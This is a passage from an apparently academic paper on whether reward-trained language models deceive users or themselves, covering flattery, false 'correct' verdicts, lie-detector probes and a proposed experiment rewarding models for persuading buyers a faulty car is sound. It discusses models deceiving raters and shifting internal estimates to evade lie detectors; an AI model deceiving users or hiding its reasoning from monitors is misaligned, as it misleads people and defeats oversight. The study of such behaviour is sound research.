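If G and L are both 1, d₁ is 0.3 and d₂ is 0.1, the left side is 0.4, so the false estimate pays as long as it loses the model less than 0.4 elsewhere. But if the judge reads a single answer, and the model would write the same words either way, d₁ equals d₂ and the left side is zero. A false estimate can then only do harm. (For either kind of falsehood to spread, it must also earn more than honesty.)

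The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2010), in *Deceiving Ourselves About Self-Deception*, asked von Hippel and Trivers why "unconscious robots" would "bother to misinform themselves". The answer depends on whether the robot could be caught, not on whether it is conscious. A model judged on one answer seems to have no reason to misinform itself, because it doesn't blush or stammer when it says something false. But a judge who asks follow-up questions may notice that a model praises a poem and then recommends rewriting every line. A model whose estimate of the poem's quality had risen would be less likely to contradict itself.

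Inspecting a model's internal states could have a similar effect. Park and colleagues recommend "AI lie detectors", which check whether a system's internal activity represents its statements as true. Rewarding a model for passing such a test would give it an audience that could partly read its internal states. Training might then make the model more honest, but it might instead change the model's internal estimate to match the false report, or move the accurate estimate to where the detector would miss it.

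Reward might also change a model's estimate when there is no one to persuade. If the model's verdict depends closely on its estimate, raising the estimate is one way to produce the rewarded verdict. This may have happened to Bottman and Oblomkov's models, which earned points for saying "correct" whether or not it convinced anyone. If the higher estimates caused the false verdicts, the error in the estimates was a step towards the reward and could be purposive. If training changed the verdicts directly and the estimates rose alongside them, the error was a by-product.

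### Which effects count

These verdicts also depend on whether a disposition's later effects can be among its functions. A disposition to flatter makes praise more probable, the user reads the praise and overrates the poem, and this leads to a high rating. On Fagerberg and Garson's view, only the first effect, making praise more probable, is the disposition's function.

| Case | If later effects can be functions | If only the first effect can be a function |
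|---|---|---|
| Flattery with an unchanged estimate | Deceives the user, if it earned reward by misleading raters | Functions to produce praise, so does not deceive the user |
| Reasoning towards the rewarded answer | Deceives readers, or the model, if it persisted because it misled them | Functions to produce supporting arguments, so deceives nobody |
| Confident guess | Deceives the user only if its confidence persisted because it misled raters | Functions to produce a confident answer, so deceives nobody |
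| Shifted estimate | Self-deception for Smith, if a separate component persisted because it made the estimate false | The same, but only if that component changes the estimate directly |

Oddly, the stricter view excludes the flattering model, which seems a fairly clear case of deception, but can still include the model with a false estimate. It would exclude that model too if the component that raised the estimate did so by suppressing signs of the poem's faults, because the component's only function would then be to suppress those signs.

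Krstić accepts that functions are proximal but would probably not accept these verdicts. He could describe the model's behaviour as making the poem seem good, just as "playing dead" describes the snake's. Misleading would then be the behaviour's function, and approval a further result. But the verdict would depend on how we describe the behaviour, as it did with belladonna. Later effects seem to matter whether or not we call them functions, so it is probably simpler to allow distal functions here.

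### An experiment with matched models

Researchers could test whether a distortion is purposive by training copies of the same model with and without a reward for misleading people. Suppose each copy reads a mechanic's report on a used car and advises a buyer who hasn't seen the report. Half the cars are faulty.

Some of the copies, the persuaders, would earn a point whenever the buyer came to believe that the car was sound. The control copies' favourable answers would earn a point at random, whatever the buyer believed, with the same probability as the persuaders' favourable answers at that stage of training. Both groups would then receive the same average reward for favourable answers, but only the persuaders would gain by making them convincing. For half the copies in each group, the buyer would also question the model before deciding.

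The researchers would measure reports and estimates separately. For reports, they should use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, because Shkolnikov found that random sampling can produce a false answer even when the model gives the true one a higher probability. For estimates, they could refit probes after training and give the model an unrewarded task that uses the same information, such as working out a repair budget. They should do this before the model advises the buyer, or in a separate conversation, because its own sales talk might affect the result.

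If both groups praised faulty cars equally often and equally convincingly, the reward for good news would be enough to explain the praise. If the persuaders' praise misled more buyers than the other group's, and did so in repeated training runs, misleading buyers would be part of why they wrote it, and the persuaders would be deceiving buyers in the functional sense. If the persuaders still budgeted correctly for repairs, there would be no sign that they had deceived themselves.

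Suppose instead that the estimates also became too favourable. If this happened equally in both groups, it could be a side effect of training the models to give good news, or it could be how they came to give it. To find out, the researchers could train further copies while correcting the estimate, by adjusting the model's internal activity whenever it represented a faulty car as sound. If these copies learned to praise faulty cars just as quickly and convincingly, the false estimate had contributed nothing and was a by-product. (The researchers would need to check that the correction didn't disrupt anything else.)

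The results would best fit Trivers's hypothesis if the shift were larger among the persuaders, especially those whose buyers asked questions, and if the copies whose estimates the researchers had corrected were less successful. That would be good evidence that the estimate had become false because a false estimate helped to mislead buyers. Smith's definition would still require evidence of a separate component that caused the error, and Krstić's would require evidence that the model's behaviour came from a motive or a strategy.
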